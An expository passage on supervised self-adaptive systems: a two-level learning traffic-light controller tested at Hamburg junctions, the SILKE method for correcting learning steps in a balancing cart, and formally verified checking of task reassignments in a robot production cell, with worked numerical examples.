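Here m is a phase's minimum duration, C is the cycle length and T is the total time for transitions. Suppose a junction has three phases with a minimum of 10 seconds each, a cycle of 90 seconds and 20 seconds of transitions. This leaves 40 seconds to distribute. Weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 add 8, 20 and 12 seconds, so the phases last 18, 30 and 22 seconds. No choice of weights can reduce a phase to less than 10 seconds.

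The ordinary controller also keeps its built-in safety mechanisms and can run the junction without the learning layer. Sommer's short follow-up on the same project, *Towards a decentralized intelligent traffic management system*, mentions all-red periods between phases to avoid accidents.

Fixed timings prevent conflicting green lights, but queues can still form because a plan that respects every minimum may give the busiest road too little green time. Pedestrians get their minimum crossing time, but the learning layer is scored on average vehicle delay, so shortening a pedestrian's wait does not improve its score.

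### From an unfamiliar situation to a new rule

Wire loops in the road surface detect passing vehicles. The observer counts the vehicles at each signal group (a set of lights that always show the same colour) over the last ten cycles and converts the count to vehicles per hour. A window of two cycles would react sooner but would also pick up more random fluctuations. The observer also estimates the average delay, meaning the extra time a vehicle needs compared with driving through the junction without stopping. It makes no forecasts, so the situation description contains only one traffic flow for each signal group and one delay.

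On level 1, a rule's condition is a range of flows for every signal group, its action is a signal plan, and its prediction is the delay under that plan.

In a simple example, a junction has two signal groups of one lane each, and its controller has two rules. Level 2 created plan A for flows of 300 and 600 vehicles per hour, and plan B for 500 and 400. After a concert, the loops measure flows of 600 and 500, which match neither rule. Level 1 requests a new plan from level 2, but the lights have to keep working while the search runs.

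Level 1 therefore looks for the rule whose original flows are closest to the new ones. The distance is √(300² + 100²), or about 316, for plan A and √(100² + 100²), or about 141, for plan B, so level 1 picks plan B and checks its capacity. If a lane can release 1,800 vehicles per hour under constant green and has 42 seconds of green in a 90-second cycle, up to 1,800 × 42/90 = 840 vehicles per hour can pass. With 36 seconds of green, the other lane can handle 720. Both capacities exceed the measured flows, so level 1 copies the rule, widens the copy's ranges to include the new flows and runs plan B. If plan B had too little capacity, level 1 would check the next closest rule. If no known plan had enough, it would use a default plan.

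Meanwhile, level 2 sets up its traffic model with flows of 600 and 500. Its evolutionary algorithm starts with random plans and searches for the one with the lowest delay in the model. The best plan becomes a new rule's action. With Prothmann's preferred tolerance of 60 vehicles per hour and lane, the rule covers flows from 540 to 660 in one lane and from 440 to 560 in the other. The rule's first prediction is the delay calculated by the model.

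If the traffic is still within these ranges the next time level 1 chooses a plan, level 1 compares the new rule with the widened copy and runs the plan with the lower predicted delay. It keeps that plan for at least two cycles, then uses the observed delay to correct the prediction.

### A classifier system without random trials

Plain XCS would try random actions and newly bred rules on the working system. At a junction with thousands of possible plans, most random choices would greatly increase delay. Prothmann's modified classifier system, XCS-T, takes all new plans from level 2, and level 1 always runs the matching plan with the best prediction. The only other rules XCS-T creates are widened copies of existing ones, which also have to pass the capacity check.

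The earlier paper *Towards distributed adaptive control for road traffic junction signals* also proposed a classifier system for each junction, with feedback from traffic simulations. Prothmann's design adds the division into two levels.

### How level 2 estimates delay

Level 2 can use either AIMSUN, a simulator that models each vehicle separately, or a much faster formula by the traffic researcher F. V. Webster. The formula, in the slightly simplified version that Prothmann uses, gives the average delay t in seconds for one traffic movement:

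t = 0.9 · [ C(1 − f)² / (2(1 − M/S)) + 1800g² / (M(1 − g)) ]

C is the cycle length, f is the share of the cycle that is green, M is the traffic flow, and S is the flow that could pass under constant green. The ratio g = M/(f · S) is the fraction of the movement's capacity that the traffic uses. The first term is the delay if vehicles arrive at regular intervals, and the second adds the delay that random arrivals cause.

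With a 70-second cycle, 30 seconds of green and an S of 1,800 vehicles per hour, capacity is about 771 vehicles per hour. The formula gives a delay of about 23 seconds at 600 vehicles per hour. At 750, a 25% increase in traffic, the delay is 91 seconds, about four times as long. Prothmann notes that the formula overestimates delay close to capacity. A search that relies on it may therefore reject plans that would work well on a busy street.

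The search keeps the best plans of each generation, so ranking them correctly matters more than estimating their exact delays. Prothmann checked the rankings against the averages of 100 four-hour simulations per plan. The formula put between 22 and 23 per cent of pairs in the wrong order. AIMSUN did better on 50 random plans after simulating only ten minutes of traffic, but for 15 plans of similar quality it had to simulate at least 75 minutes to beat the formula.

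Random arrivals can also hide small differences between plans. Prothmann compared two plans with average delays of 33.3 and 34.3 seconds in heavy traffic. When he simulated them with different random arrivals, the worse plan appeared better in 29 per cent of comparisons. This fell to 8 per cent when he used the same arrivals for both, so he recommends using the same arrivals throughout a search.

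### Results for two junctions in Hamburg

Prothmann tested the system on models of two real junctions in Hamburg. The three-armed junction on Kollaustraße has seven signal groups for motor traffic, and the four-armed one on Alsterkrugchaussee has ten. A traffic census supplied vehicle counts for each turning movement in 15-minute intervals from 6 a.m. to 7 p.m. on a normal workday. Prothmann compared the system with the city's own signal plans, which change once, at noon.

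Each test covered three consecutive days, and Prothmann averaged ten repetitions with different random arrivals. The controller started day 1 with no rules and kept what it had learned for days 2 and 3. The table shows how much it reduced average delay compared with the city's plans, and how many searches it started:

| Junction and method for estimating delay | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Searches on day 1 | Searches on day 3 |
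|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-armed, formula | 13.7% | 14.3% | 14.9% | 85 | 38 |
| Three-armed, AIMSUN | 15.4% | 16.1% | 16.6% | 131 | 29 |
| Four-armed, formula | 20.9% | 20.5% | 21.2% | 99 | 59 |
| Four-armed, AIMSUN | 20.8% | 21.1% | 23.2% | 145 | 33 |

All these results come from simulation, and neither Prothmann nor Sommer reports a field trial.

The reduction in delay on day 1 is almost as large as on day 3, so the controller does not need days of experience to be useful. The stored rules mainly save computation. At the four-armed junction with AIMSUN, the number of searches fell from 145 to 33, while the reduction in delay grew by only 2.4 percentage points.

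Some of the learning controller's advantage may come from how the comparison was set up. The real lights at the four-armed junction adjust some of their green times to traffic. Prothmann did not have the software to simulate this, so he gave the affected signal groups their longest permitted green in every cycle. He expects this to matter little, but it means the simulated city controller could not adapt to traffic. The learning controller also had extra detectors. A comparison with SCOOT, an adaptive system that cities already use, would show more clearly what learning adds.

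The three days also used the same workday demand. Every situation was new to the controller at the start of day 1, but the experiment included no football match, accident or closed road. Prothmann argues for learning during operation largely because of such events.

### Creating green waves between junctions

If each junction minimises only its own delay, it may stop vehicles that its neighbour has just released. Engineers avoid this with green waves, in which successive lights turn green as a group of vehicles arrives. *Organic traffic light control for urban road networks* (Prothmann, Branke and colleagues, 2009) had already described a way for organic junctions to arrange green waves by exchanging messages with their neighbours, and evaluated it in simulation.

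In the version in Prothmann's thesis, each junction identifies its busiest turning movement and sends a request to the neighbour that traffic comes from. The neighbour accepts if its own busiest movement leads to the requesting junction. Accepted requests link junctions into a chain.

All junctions in the chain then need the same cycle length, or their green phases would drift out of step. If three junctions would individually work best with cycles of 70, 90 and 80 seconds, all three use 90. A cycle that is slightly too long adds little delay, whereas one that is too short can leave the busiest junction without enough capacity.

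Finally, each junction calculates its offset, which is how long after the first junction its green phase should start. It takes the previous junction's offset, adds the driving time between the two and subtracts the time its own waiting vehicles need to clear. If the drive to the second junction takes 25 seconds and its queue needs 5 seconds to clear, the offset is 20 seconds. If the drive from there to the third junction takes 30 seconds and the queue there needs 4 seconds, the third junction's offset is 46 seconds. The junctions recalculate when traffic changes, but they ignore small changes because every adjustment briefly interrupts the wave.

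Prothmann reports that coordination reduced the number of stops in simulation, which also helps to reduce fuel consumption and emissions. The junctions have counts of the vehicles making each turn but no data on the vehicles' full routes, so they can create a green wave along a road that few drivers follow from end to end. A wave for the busiest stream can also hold up several smaller streams that together carry more vehicles. To deal with such conflicts, Prothmann added a regional manager with a model of the whole network, which makes the distributed supervision multi-level. Individual junctions still select their own signal plans.

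### When the model differs from the street

Prothmann's experiments only partly test how the system copes with an inaccurate model. He used AIMSUN to represent the street in every experiment, and in half of them level 2 also used AIMSUN as its model. To avoid making the model too accurate, he gave level 2 only the flows that the detectors had measured and used different random arrivals in its simulations. But where both used AIMSUN, the drivers and roads in the model still followed the same program as those in the simulated street. He also had not calibrated the models against traffic at the real junctions.

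The experiments with Webster's formula are a better test because level 2 then used a much cruder model than the one simulating the street. Delays fell only slightly less than with AIMSUN, which suggests that the method can work with a fairly inaccurate model. The AIMSUN version could also store more rules and ran more searches on day 1, which Prothmann considers the more likely reason for its small advantage at the three-armed junction.

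Level 1 is supposed to correct the model's remaining errors, but it can correct predictions only for plans that it uses. Suppose an existing plan has an accurate predicted delay of 25 seconds, and the model predicts 20 seconds for a new plan whose actual delay is 35. Level 1 runs the new plan immediately. With a learning rate of 0.2, the prediction rises to 23 seconds after one evaluation and 25.4 after a second, so level 1 returns to the old plan. By then, the bad plan has run for four cycles, or at most eight minutes.

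Now suppose the model predicts a 30-second delay for a new plan that would really cause a 20-second delay. Level 1 keeps using the old plan, so the mistake goes undetected. Plain XCS might find the better plan through a random trial, but XCS-T avoids random trials to protect drivers.

The correction also requires an independent measurement of delay, which a single loop per signal group cannot provide. Prothmann suggests that junctions with fixed-time plans could calculate the delay from measured flows and green times using Webster's formula. If level 2 used the same formula, the prediction and the supposed observation would come from the same calculation, so level 1 could not detect the formula's errors. Cameras or additional loops that measure queues would avoid this problem.

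Overload is particularly hard to model. In Prothmann's simulations, the size of the road network limits how long queues can grow. On a real street, a queue can extend into the next junction and block traffic that was not part of the original jam.

### When traffic changes faster than the search

On day 1, the controller at the four-armed junction started a search about every five and a half minutes. To prevent a backlog, Prothmann stopped each search after 12 generations, or about 300 simulations. On Prothmann's computer, AIMSUN took about 0.8 seconds to simulate 45 minutes of light traffic, so a search took about four minutes, and longer in heavy traffic. Current processors would shorten the search, but a larger junction or a more detailed model would lengthen it.

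If the traffic changes during a search, the new plan may arrive too late, but the controller stores the rule for the next time similar traffic occurs. In the meantime, the junction runs an older plan with enough capacity for the flows that the observer reported.

Those reported flows can be out of date too. At the start of the morning peak, the four-armed junction did slightly worse with the learning controller than with the city's plan. Traffic was growing quickly, and the observer's ten-cycle average lagged behind. With 90-second cycles, the average covers 15 minutes, so it describes traffic from about seven minutes earlier, a delay that a faster search would not fix.

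Prothmann suggests a shorter averaging window or the use of data from earlier days. Sommer proposes giving level 2 a forecast, so that the new plan suits the traffic expected when the search ends. He notes that researchers had already used neural networks to predict traffic flow up to 15 minutes ahead. But unusual events are the hardest to forecast, and a wrong forecast would make level 2 prepare for traffic that never arrives.

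### Faulty detectors and false data

A broken detector can mislead both levels at once. Suppose a loop reports no vehicles in a lane where 500 arrive per hour. Level 2 simulates an empty lane and may give it only the minimum green time. If that minimum is 10 seconds in a 90-second cycle, 200 vehicles per hour can pass, so the queue grows by 300 vehicles per hour.

The controller may even record an improvement. It weights each signal group's delay by its measured flow when calculating the junction's average delay, so a group with a measured flow of zero doesn't count. The other lanes benefit from the extra green time, and the reported average falls while the hidden queue grows.

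The minimum green keeps some vehicles moving, but operators also need to detect the fault. They can compare each loop's readings with its usual ones for that time of day and with the number of vehicles leaving the previous junction. A camera or a second loop further up the road can reveal a queue the first loop misses. If the readings disagree, the controller should stop updating its rules and return to the engineer's plan for that time of day. It should also discard any rules it created from the faulty data, or it may use them again after the repair.

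Research has shown that false vehicle data can also mislead adaptive signals. Junctions that receive messages from vehicles should verify the sender and check the messages against data from loops or cameras. Limiting how far green times can move from the engineer's plan reduces the damage from false data that passes these checks. The minimum greens and clearing times belong in the ordinary controller, where neither vehicle messages nor the learning layer can change them. False data might then cause delays but could not give conflicting movements a green light at the same time.

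### Learned signal control since then

Since Prothmann's thesis, much of the research on learned signal control has moved to deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network through rewards. Researchers still train and test most of these controllers in simulators. In 2025, the difference between simulated and real traffic was still a central obstacle to using them on the street.

Many designs also set fixed minimum green and clearing times that the learner cannot override. The network proposes the next phase, and a conventional program blocks any change that would shorten either time. Some researchers also add safety to the reward, for example by penalising conflicts between simulated vehicles. Such a penalty makes dangerous choices less likely but cannot rule them out, as the fixed program can.

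Neural networks can handle more detailed data than a table of flow ranges can, such as the position of each approaching vehicle. But an engineer can read a rule in XCS-T, see which traffic it covers and delete it if its plan is bad. A neural network has no separate rule to delete, so correcting one bad response usually means retraining the network and testing it again.

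## A robot that learns to move: supervising the learning itself

In the flock and at the Hamburg junctions, the controller learned and the system below it followed fixed rules. A robot that improves its own movements reverses this arrangement. The supervised system is the robot's motor controllers, which change their rules while it moves, and the observer/controller has to prevent a wrong change from making the robot fall. Werner Brockmann at the University of Osnabrück, Erik Maehle at the University of Lübeck and their colleagues worked on this problem within the organic computing programme. Their Organic Robot Control Architecture (ORCA) watches the robot's parts for signs of trouble. A second method, SILKE ("System to Immunize Learning Knowledge-based Elements"), checks every learning step.

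A robot that learns during operation produces its own training data. Each change to its rules alters how it moves, which affects the situations it meets and what it learns next. Brockmann's group called such a loop potentially chaotic, because two robots that start almost alike can end up behaving quite differently. The data are also noisy, and they are patchy because a robot spends most of its time in a few ordinary situations. As in XCS, faster learning gives a single bad reading more influence.

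### Working units and watching units

ORCA divides the robot's software into basic control units and organic control units. A basic unit may drive a joint, coordinate the joints of a leg, or set the rhythm in which the legs step. The organic units monitor the basic ones and change their settings when something looks wrong. The robot can still walk without the organic units as long as nothing breaks.

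The units exchange health signals, which are numbers between 0 (faulty) and 1 (normal). Suppose a knee motor usually draws 0.3 amperes during a step and now draws 0.9. The unit that monitors the knee lowers its health signal, although it can't distinguish between a worn gear, a stuck foot and a broken current sensor. Designers therefore don't have to list every possible fault in advance, but a low value doesn't identify the right remedy.

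Higher units combine the health signals from the units below them. If a leg's three joints have health values of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.2, their mean of 0.7 hides the weak joint, just as the mean temperature hid the cold room. The minimum, 0.2, shows that the leg may not be able to carry the robot's weight. But if the leg's unit always takes the minimum, a false alarm from one sensor will make the whole leg look unhealthy.

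The group used OSCAR, its six-legged walking robot, mainly to study faults. If a leg fails, the robot can stop using it and rearrange the steps of the others. This tests whether the architecture can cope with damage, but it provides little evidence about whether supervision makes learning safer. The clearest measurements of that come from a simpler machine, a cart that balances a pendulum.

### How SILKE corrects a learning step

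SILKE works with controllers in which each parameter applies to a particular kind of situation. The group used fuzzy systems, which hold a grid of rules and blend the outputs of the rules closest to the current situation. For a pendulum, one rule might give the motor voltage for a tilt of 4 degrees, and its neighbours the voltages for 2 and 6 degrees. At 5 degrees, the controller averages the voltages for 4 and 6 degrees. A learning step changes only the rules near the current tilt, so one mistake cannot ruin the whole controller.

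After each step, a small observer/controller compares the changed parameter with its neighbours and moves it towards the value they suggest. In its simplest form, the correction is

p ← p + λ(m − p)

Here p is the parameter after the learning step, m is the average of its neighbours, and λ is the adjustment rate, between 0 and 1. At 0, SILKE is off. At 1, the value depends only on the neighbours, and the learning step has no effect.

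Suppose the rules for 2, 4 and 6 degrees give 1, 2 and 3 volts. A faulty reading then makes the learner raise the middle rule from 2 to 5 volts. The neighbours average 2 volts, so with λ = 0.5 the corrected value is 5 + 0.5 × (2 − 5) = 3.5 volts. This removes half of the error before the robot uses the rule again. If the learner leaves the rule alone and SILKE repeats the correction, the value falls to 2.75 volts and then to about 2.4.

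The observer compares the changed parameter only with those around it and ignores the robot's movements, which makes the check fast enough to run after every step. For the same reason, SILKE cannot detect a rule that fits its neighbours perfectly but makes the robot fall. If all three rules are wrong in the same way, SILKE will leave them as they are.

The averaging formula favours smooth responses. Designers can replace it with one that enforces another property, such as monotonicity, which would require the voltage never to fall as the tilt grows. An older technique from Brockmann's work, published in 1992, marks certain rules so that learning cannot change them. If the rules at the edges are well chosen, the controller always pushes the pendulum back before it reaches a dangerous angle. The fixed minimum green times in Prothmann's traffic controller serve the same purpose.

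### Using health signals to guide learning

In *A Framework for Controlled Self-optimisation in Modular System Architectures*, Brockmann, Rosemann and Maehle combine local observer/controllers that correct the learning steps with health signals that adjust the learning process when something unusual happens.

One simple way to do this is to multiply the learning rate by the health signal. In the example, full health let the faulty reading move the rule from 2 to 5 volts. If the angle sensor's health signal drops to 0.2, the learner makes only a fifth of that change and moves the rule to 2.6 volts. SILKE then pulls it back to 2.3. Together, the lower learning rate and SILKE reduce the error from 3 volts to 0.3.

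When the health signal is poor, the controller can also redirect learning by raising the adjustment rate to give the neighbours more weight than the new data. With λ = 0.8, SILKE would reduce the 5 volts to 2.6 even at the full learning rate. Alternatively, the controller could exclude the affected rules from learning until the signal recovers.

Whether slower learning helps depends on the fault. If a sensor is faulty, its data are misleading and the robot should learn less from them. If a motor has worn out, the data are accurate but the old rules are out of date, so the robot needs to learn faster. Both faults can produce the same low number. A controller that always slows learning will protect the robot from bad data but will leave it limping for longer when a motor has worn out.

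Brockmann and colleagues state that their framework lets a designer guarantee important dynamic properties of the system in advance. This is a stronger guarantee than most learning controllers can offer, but it does not cover the stability of the whole machine. For example, a designer can limit how sharply the voltage may change from one rule to the next, and the pendulum can still fall while the controller stays within that limit. Proving that the whole machine stays stable would require a mathematical model, which this kind of learning does without.

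### Balancing a pendulum on a real cart

In 2007 the group tested SILKE on a motor-driven cart that had to move back and forth to keep a freely swinging rod upright on top of it. The design made this difficult. The cart weighed 2.34 kilograms and the rod only 0.1, so the motor had to accelerate a heavy body to balance a light one. The gears had about half a millimetre of play in each direction, and the wheels could slip. The researchers added no artificial fault, so these flaws were the only disturbance.

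A conventional controller kept the cart near its target position, while a fuzzy controller learned to balance the rod, receiving a correction every 10 milliseconds. The fuzzy controller started with a few rules that stopped the rod from tipping over but no useful rules for small tilts. The group left these rules open to change so that SILKE would have to work without a fixed safety margin.

| Angle controller | Swings in the first seconds | Swings afterwards |
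|---|---|---|
| Initial rules, no learning | about 3° | about 3° |
| Learning without SILKE | more than 8° | about 0.7° |
| Learning with SILKE, λ = 0.5 | much smaller than without SILKE | about 0.5° |

Without supervision, learning first made the controller worse, and the swings grew to more than twice those of the untrained controller. This was probably because learning had altered some of the rules that kept the rod from tipping. After about five seconds, or 500 corrections, the controller was far better than at the start. SILKE made this early phase shorter and milder, which is the more important result for a robot that could break during those seconds. The later gain from 0.7 to 0.5 degrees is about two steps of the angle sensor, which had a resolution of 0.11 degrees.

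The learned rules differed too. After 30 seconds without SILKE, the controller's response was jagged and very steep around the upright position. In places it pushed less hard at a larger tilt than at a smaller one. With SILKE and a learning rate that fell over time, the response was smooth even for large tilts that had rarely occurred, because the correction spreads what the controller has learned across neighbouring rules.

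No single adjustment rate was best on every measure. At a rate of 0.5, the controller learned quickly and the swings were smallest, but the rules kept shifting back and forth, and in the long run the cart used more energy than at 0.7 or above. If the rate was too high, the controller could no longer adapt quickly. The researchers thought a fairly wide range would work, which matters because nobody can test every setting on a robot that might fall.

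They then kept λ at 0.5 and let the learning rate decline, halving every 20 seconds. The cart moved less and used less energy, although the angle error was slightly larger. They suggested that chance in the first few seconds might explain the difference, and the published figures don't show the spread across repeated runs. SILKE was on in every test with a falling learning rate, so these tests don't show how much slower learning would have achieved alone.

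The test also ended too early to show the main drawback of this setting. After 30 seconds the learning rate was still about 35 per cent of its starting value. After ten minutes it would be less than a billionth of that value, and a robot that damaged a leg at that point could not learn to walk differently. Something would have to raise the rate again, and a health signal is an obvious candidate.

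### When one learned skill hands over to another

The following year the group gave the cart a harder task: swinging the hanging pendulum up and then balancing it. A separate learning controller handled each phase, and a fixed program switched between them according to the pendulum's angle and speed.

The swing-up controller calculated how fast an ideal pendulum would have to move to come to rest at the top, then multiplied this speed by a factor to allow for friction. Learning raised the factor if the pendulum fell short and lowered it if the pendulum shot past the top.

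Switching from the swing-up controller to the balancing controller makes it hard to correct the right one. An action affects the pendulum only after a delay, so the effect of the swing-up controller's last push appears when the balancing controller is already in charge. If learning switched at the same instant, the balancing controller might be corrected for the swing-up controller's bad push. The group's solution, ELISE, gradually reduces learning in the old controller while increasing it in the new one. With a linear fade over 200 milliseconds, the old controller would learn at 75 per cent of its usual rate after 50 milliseconds and the new one at 25 per cent.

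ELISE also logs switches between swing-up and balancing. If the cart changes to balancing and immediately back, the swing-up has failed to prepare the pendulum properly, so ELISE gives the learners extra corrections. This observer detects a pattern in the robot's behaviour over time that SILKE cannot detect by comparing neighbouring parameters.

### When the neighbours are wrong

SILKE assumes that similar situations need similar responses, and friction breaks this assumption. Suppose the cart's motor needs at least 1.2 volts to move. The right response jumps from −1.5 volts at a tilt of −1 degree to +1.5 volts at +1 degree. If the rule for +3 degrees gives 2.5 volts, the average of the two rules next to the one for +1 degree is (−1.5 + 2.5)/2 = 0.5 volts. With λ = 0.5, SILKE reduces a correct 1.5 volts to 1.0, and the cart stands still while the rod begins to fall.

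The group recognised this problem in its own experiment. A separate program roughly compensated for friction, and if that program was poorly set, the learning controller would have needed such a jump. A monotonicity rule would allow the jump, since −1.5, 1.5 and 2.5 are in rising order. But the designer has to know that the jump belongs there, and learning was supposed to make such knowledge unnecessary.

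A poor health signal can make this worse. If the correct value in the rule for 4 degrees is now 5 volts and the neighbours stay at 1 and 3, learning and correction settle at 3.5 volts at full health. If the health signal cuts the learning rate to 0.2 and λ stays at 0.5, they settle at 2.5 volts, because each learning step is weaker while SILKE's correction is as strong as before. The robot then stays further from the right response, however long it practises.

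Health signals can raise false alarms and miss real faults. Rough ground raises the current in every joint, which can look like a fault and slow the learning just when the robot needs new movements. If the watching unit learns what is normal from recent data, it can miss a slowly failing motor because the baseline shifts as the motor wears. Comparing a joint with the same joint on the other legs would catch some of these cases, as long as the legs don't all wear out together.

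### Supervising updates in large neural networks

SILKE needs parameters with a local meaning. The rule for 4 degrees affects tilts near 4 degrees, and its neighbours are the rules for similar tilts. But in a large neural network, a single weight may influence the response to almost any input, and the weight stored next to it may do something unrelated, so averaging the two would damage the network.

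Methods for continual learning, in which a network learns new tasks one after another without losing the old ones, therefore look for other points of comparison. Elastic weight consolidation, introduced in 2017, compares each weight with its own earlier value. Training minimises the error on the new task plus a penalty:

(λ/2) Σ Fᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ is the current weight, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier tasks, and Fᵢ estimates how much the old tasks depend on it. Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a weight was 0.8, and the error on the new task is ½(θ − 1.4)², which is smallest at 1.4. With λ = 1, a weight of high importance (F = 10) moves only to about 0.85. A weight of low importance (F = 0.1) moves to about 1.35.

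This protects old knowledge whether or not it was right. SILKE would flatten a correct but unusual response, while elastic weight consolidation can preserve a harmful habit because the old tasks depended on it. A fixed penalty has the same drawback as a fixed adjustment rate, since unfamiliar material needs larger changes than familiar material. Some researchers have therefore varied the penalty's strength during training, using an automatic search to set it.

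Other methods compare the network's outputs before and after an update. One common measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D = Σ q · ln(q/p), where p is the old probability of each answer and q is the new one. If the probabilities of three answers shift from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.03. If they shift to 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1 instead, it is about 0.63. A trainer can add the divergence to the training penalty, or reject an update whose divergence exceeds a limit and restore the previous weights.

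In 2025 and 2026, much of the work on updating large language models limited both such drift and where changes could occur. Developers may freeze the original weights and train a small add-on, which they can remove if it causes trouble, or they may update only a few memory entries that the new material activates strongly. The second approach restores some of the local meaning that SILKE relies on, but the entries still have no natural order for comparing neighbours.

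Measuring drift in the outputs also misses changes on inputs that nobody tests. An update can leave the answers to a thousand ordinary questions almost unchanged but alter the answer to a rare one. Similarly, testing a walking robot on level ground could miss how an update changed the way it walks on stairs.

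## A factory cell: checking every proposed change against fixed conditions

Computer scientists at the University of Augsburg wrote down the conditions that every acceptable division of tasks in a robot production cell must meet, and a small program rejects any proposal that breaks one of them. This method is stricter than SILKE, which weakens a doubtful change, or Prothmann's traffic controller, which tries a new signal plan in a simulation first.

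Florian Nafz, Jan-Philipp Steghöfer, Hella Seebach, Wolfgang Reif and their colleagues call this the Restore Invariant Approach. The supervised system consists of the robots and the carts that carry parts between them. The observer monitors the invariant, a condition that should hold at all times. If a tool breaks and the invariant no longer holds, the controller searches for a new division of tasks that restores it. Güdemann, Nafz and colleagues presented the approach in 2008 as a way to specify and build a class of organic computing systems.

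The robots run fixed programs. The controller's search may use a learning method, but the invariant and the checking program stay the same. In the group's central versions, a constraint solver or an evolutionary algorithm did the search, so this work doesn't show how well a learning controller would perform under the same check.

### Reassigning tasks after a drill breaks

*Formal modeling and verification of systems with self-x properties* (Güdemann, Ortmeier and Reif, 2006) describes a cell with three robots and two carts. The robots drill a hole in every part, insert a screw, and tighten it with a screwdriver. Each robot has the tools for all three tasks, but changing tools takes time, so each normally does only one.

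Nafz, Steghöfer and colleagues (2013), in *Formal modeling and verification of self-*, systems based on observer/controller-architectures*, gave this cell an invariant with two conditions. For parts that need all three tasks, they are:

1. For every task t in {drill, insert, tighten}, there is a robot r with assigned(r) = t.
2. For every robot r, assigned(r) ∈ available(r).

Each task must have a robot doing it, and no robot may have a task if its tool for that task is broken. The states that meet both conditions form the acceptance space, a term from organic computing.

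Suppose robot 1 drills, robot 2 inserts and robot 3 tightens. When robot 1's drill breaks, its available tools shrink to {insert, tighten} and the second condition fails. The observer reports this, and the controller stops the robots and starts a search. The table tests two proposals:

| Allocation | Robot 1 (no drill) | Robot 2 | Robot 3 | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the repair | drill | insert | tighten | holds | fails |
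| Proposal A | tighten | insert | drill | holds | holds |
| Proposal B | insert | insert | drill | fails: nobody tightens | holds |

The controller puts proposal A into effect and lets the robots restart. It discards proposal B and keeps searching.

There are 3³ = 27 ways to give each robot one task. Six of them cover all three tasks, and four of those six do not assign drilling to robot 1. An algorithm that guessed at random would find a valid allocation after about seven attempts on average, and the check would stop the invalid guesses from reaching the robots. Guessing soon becomes impractical in larger cells. With ten robots and ten tasks, only about one random allocation in 2,800 covers every task, even if all the tools work.

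### A small program that checks a large one

Checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. Finding a factor of 8,051 takes some searching, but a single division confirms that 83 is one. In the late 1980s, Manuel Blum and other computer scientists used this difference to develop "result checking", in which a second program tests every answer the first one gives. In organic computing, Rochner and Müller-Schloer proposed a guard that filters a controller's actions, but did not address whether the guard itself was correct.

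Fischer, Nafz and colleagues (2011) added that proof in *Ensuring correct self-reconfiguration in safety-critical applications by verified result checking*. They verified only the checker, not their two search programs. One of these, the constraint solver Kodkod, has about 40,000 lines of code and would be very hard to verify. The other, an evolutionary algorithm, can return invalid allocations even when it works as intended, so nobody could prove that its answers are always right.

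The checker has one procedure for each condition in the invariant. The procedure for available tools, for example, checks that every tool needed for each robot's assigned jobs is in that robot's list of working tools. The checker accepts an allocation only if all the procedures succeed.

Fischer and colleagues used KIV, a program that helps people construct mathematical proofs about software and checks each step. They proved that the procedure for available tools always finishes and returns "true" if and only if the condition holds. Both directions matter, because a checker that rejected everything would let no bad allocation through but would keep the cell idle for ever. The proof has five lemmas averaging 25 steps each, and KIV completed 77 per cent of the work automatically.

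The proof applies to procedures written in KIV's own notation. Fischer and colleagues rewrote them in Java, closely following their structure, but did not verify the Java code. An error in the translation could therefore let a bad allocation through.

When the checker rejects a proposal, the controller can search again, exclude the rejected allocation or switch to a different algorithm. None of this requires a new proof. The checker can also report which conditions failed and for how many robots, and an evolutionary algorithm can use this information to score its candidates.

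### What the group proved

The 2006 study used SMV, a model checker, which checks every possible state of a finite model. Its model contained three robots, two carts and tools that could break at any time. Güdemann and colleagues assumed, without modeling a particular search algorithm, that every repair assigns all three tasks and gives the carts different routes, and that it avoids broken tools as long as a valid allocation exists. Under these assumptions, SMV confirmed that no part goes through the tasks in the wrong order. It also confirmed that every part eventually gets all three if a valid allocation remains possible.

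A model checker needs a fixed, finite model, and the number of states grows quickly with each added robot. In *A formal framework for compositional verification of organic computing systems*, Nafz, Seebach and colleagues (2010) used KIV to prove the ordering property for any number of robots, though with only one kind of task sequence in the cell at a time. The property is that a part's record always matches the beginning of its task list, so it may read "drill" or "drill, insert", for example, but never "drill, tighten". The proof allows tools to break or return to service at any moment.

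The proof covers any number of robots because it treats each type separately. It describes a robot's behaviour as a contract, in which the robot guarantees to process parts as its role prescribes, provided it can rely on the other robots not to take or alter a part that is waiting for it. If each robot's guarantee is compatible with what the other robots rely on, the whole cell has the property. With three types of component (one that brings parts in, one that works on them and one that takes them out), this left seven statements to prove.

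The 2013 chapter extends the contracts to the observer/controller. The controller guarantees that the invariant holds whenever it lets a robot restart, and that it changes tasks only after instructing the robots to stop. The robots guarantee to stand still until the controller releases them and never to change their own tasks. Each robot also has a second signal, which indicates that a repair has taken place. Without this signal, a slow robot could miss a whole repair between two of its own steps and continue its old task.

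Nafz and colleagues proved with KIV that such contracts combine correctly. Engineers still have to prove that their own robot program fulfils its contract, but one proof is enough for identical robots. The result is a safety property, meaning something bad never happens. The 2010 and 2013 publications leave progress, such as the cell eventually finishing a part, to future work.

Fischer and colleagues report the size of their proof but no running times, and the 2013 chapter contains no figures on downtime, lost production or rejected proposals. The proofs therefore support the claim that bad allocations stay out of the cell, but they don't show that the cell would produce more than a cell that waits for a mechanic.

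### Repairing part of a larger cell

If a central controller fails, the whole cell loses its ability to repair itself. *Constraining self-organisation through corridors of correct behaviour* (Nafz, Seebach and colleagues, 2011) describes a distributed version in which a few neighbouring robots arrange the repair.

Suppose five robots work in a row and the third loses the tool for its task. It first sends the second robot a request to join a group, but that robot lacks the tool. It then sends a request to the fourth, which has the tool, so the third and fourth robots exchange tasks. Parts now have to visit the fourth robot before the third, so the second and fifth robots need updated routing: the second must send parts to the fourth, and the fifth must receive them from the third. The first robot can keep working throughout.

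If a whole robot fails, it can't send a request for help. When its neighbours stop receiving its regular "alive" messages, each starts a group of its own. The groups merge when they meet, and together they can work out which task the lost robot was doing.

A valid local repair provably restores the invariant for the whole system, but only if nothing else breaks in the part not being repaired. The method becomes slower when the nearest spare tool is far away, because the group of robots involved in the repair has to grow until it includes one that has the tool.

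### Faults that pass the check

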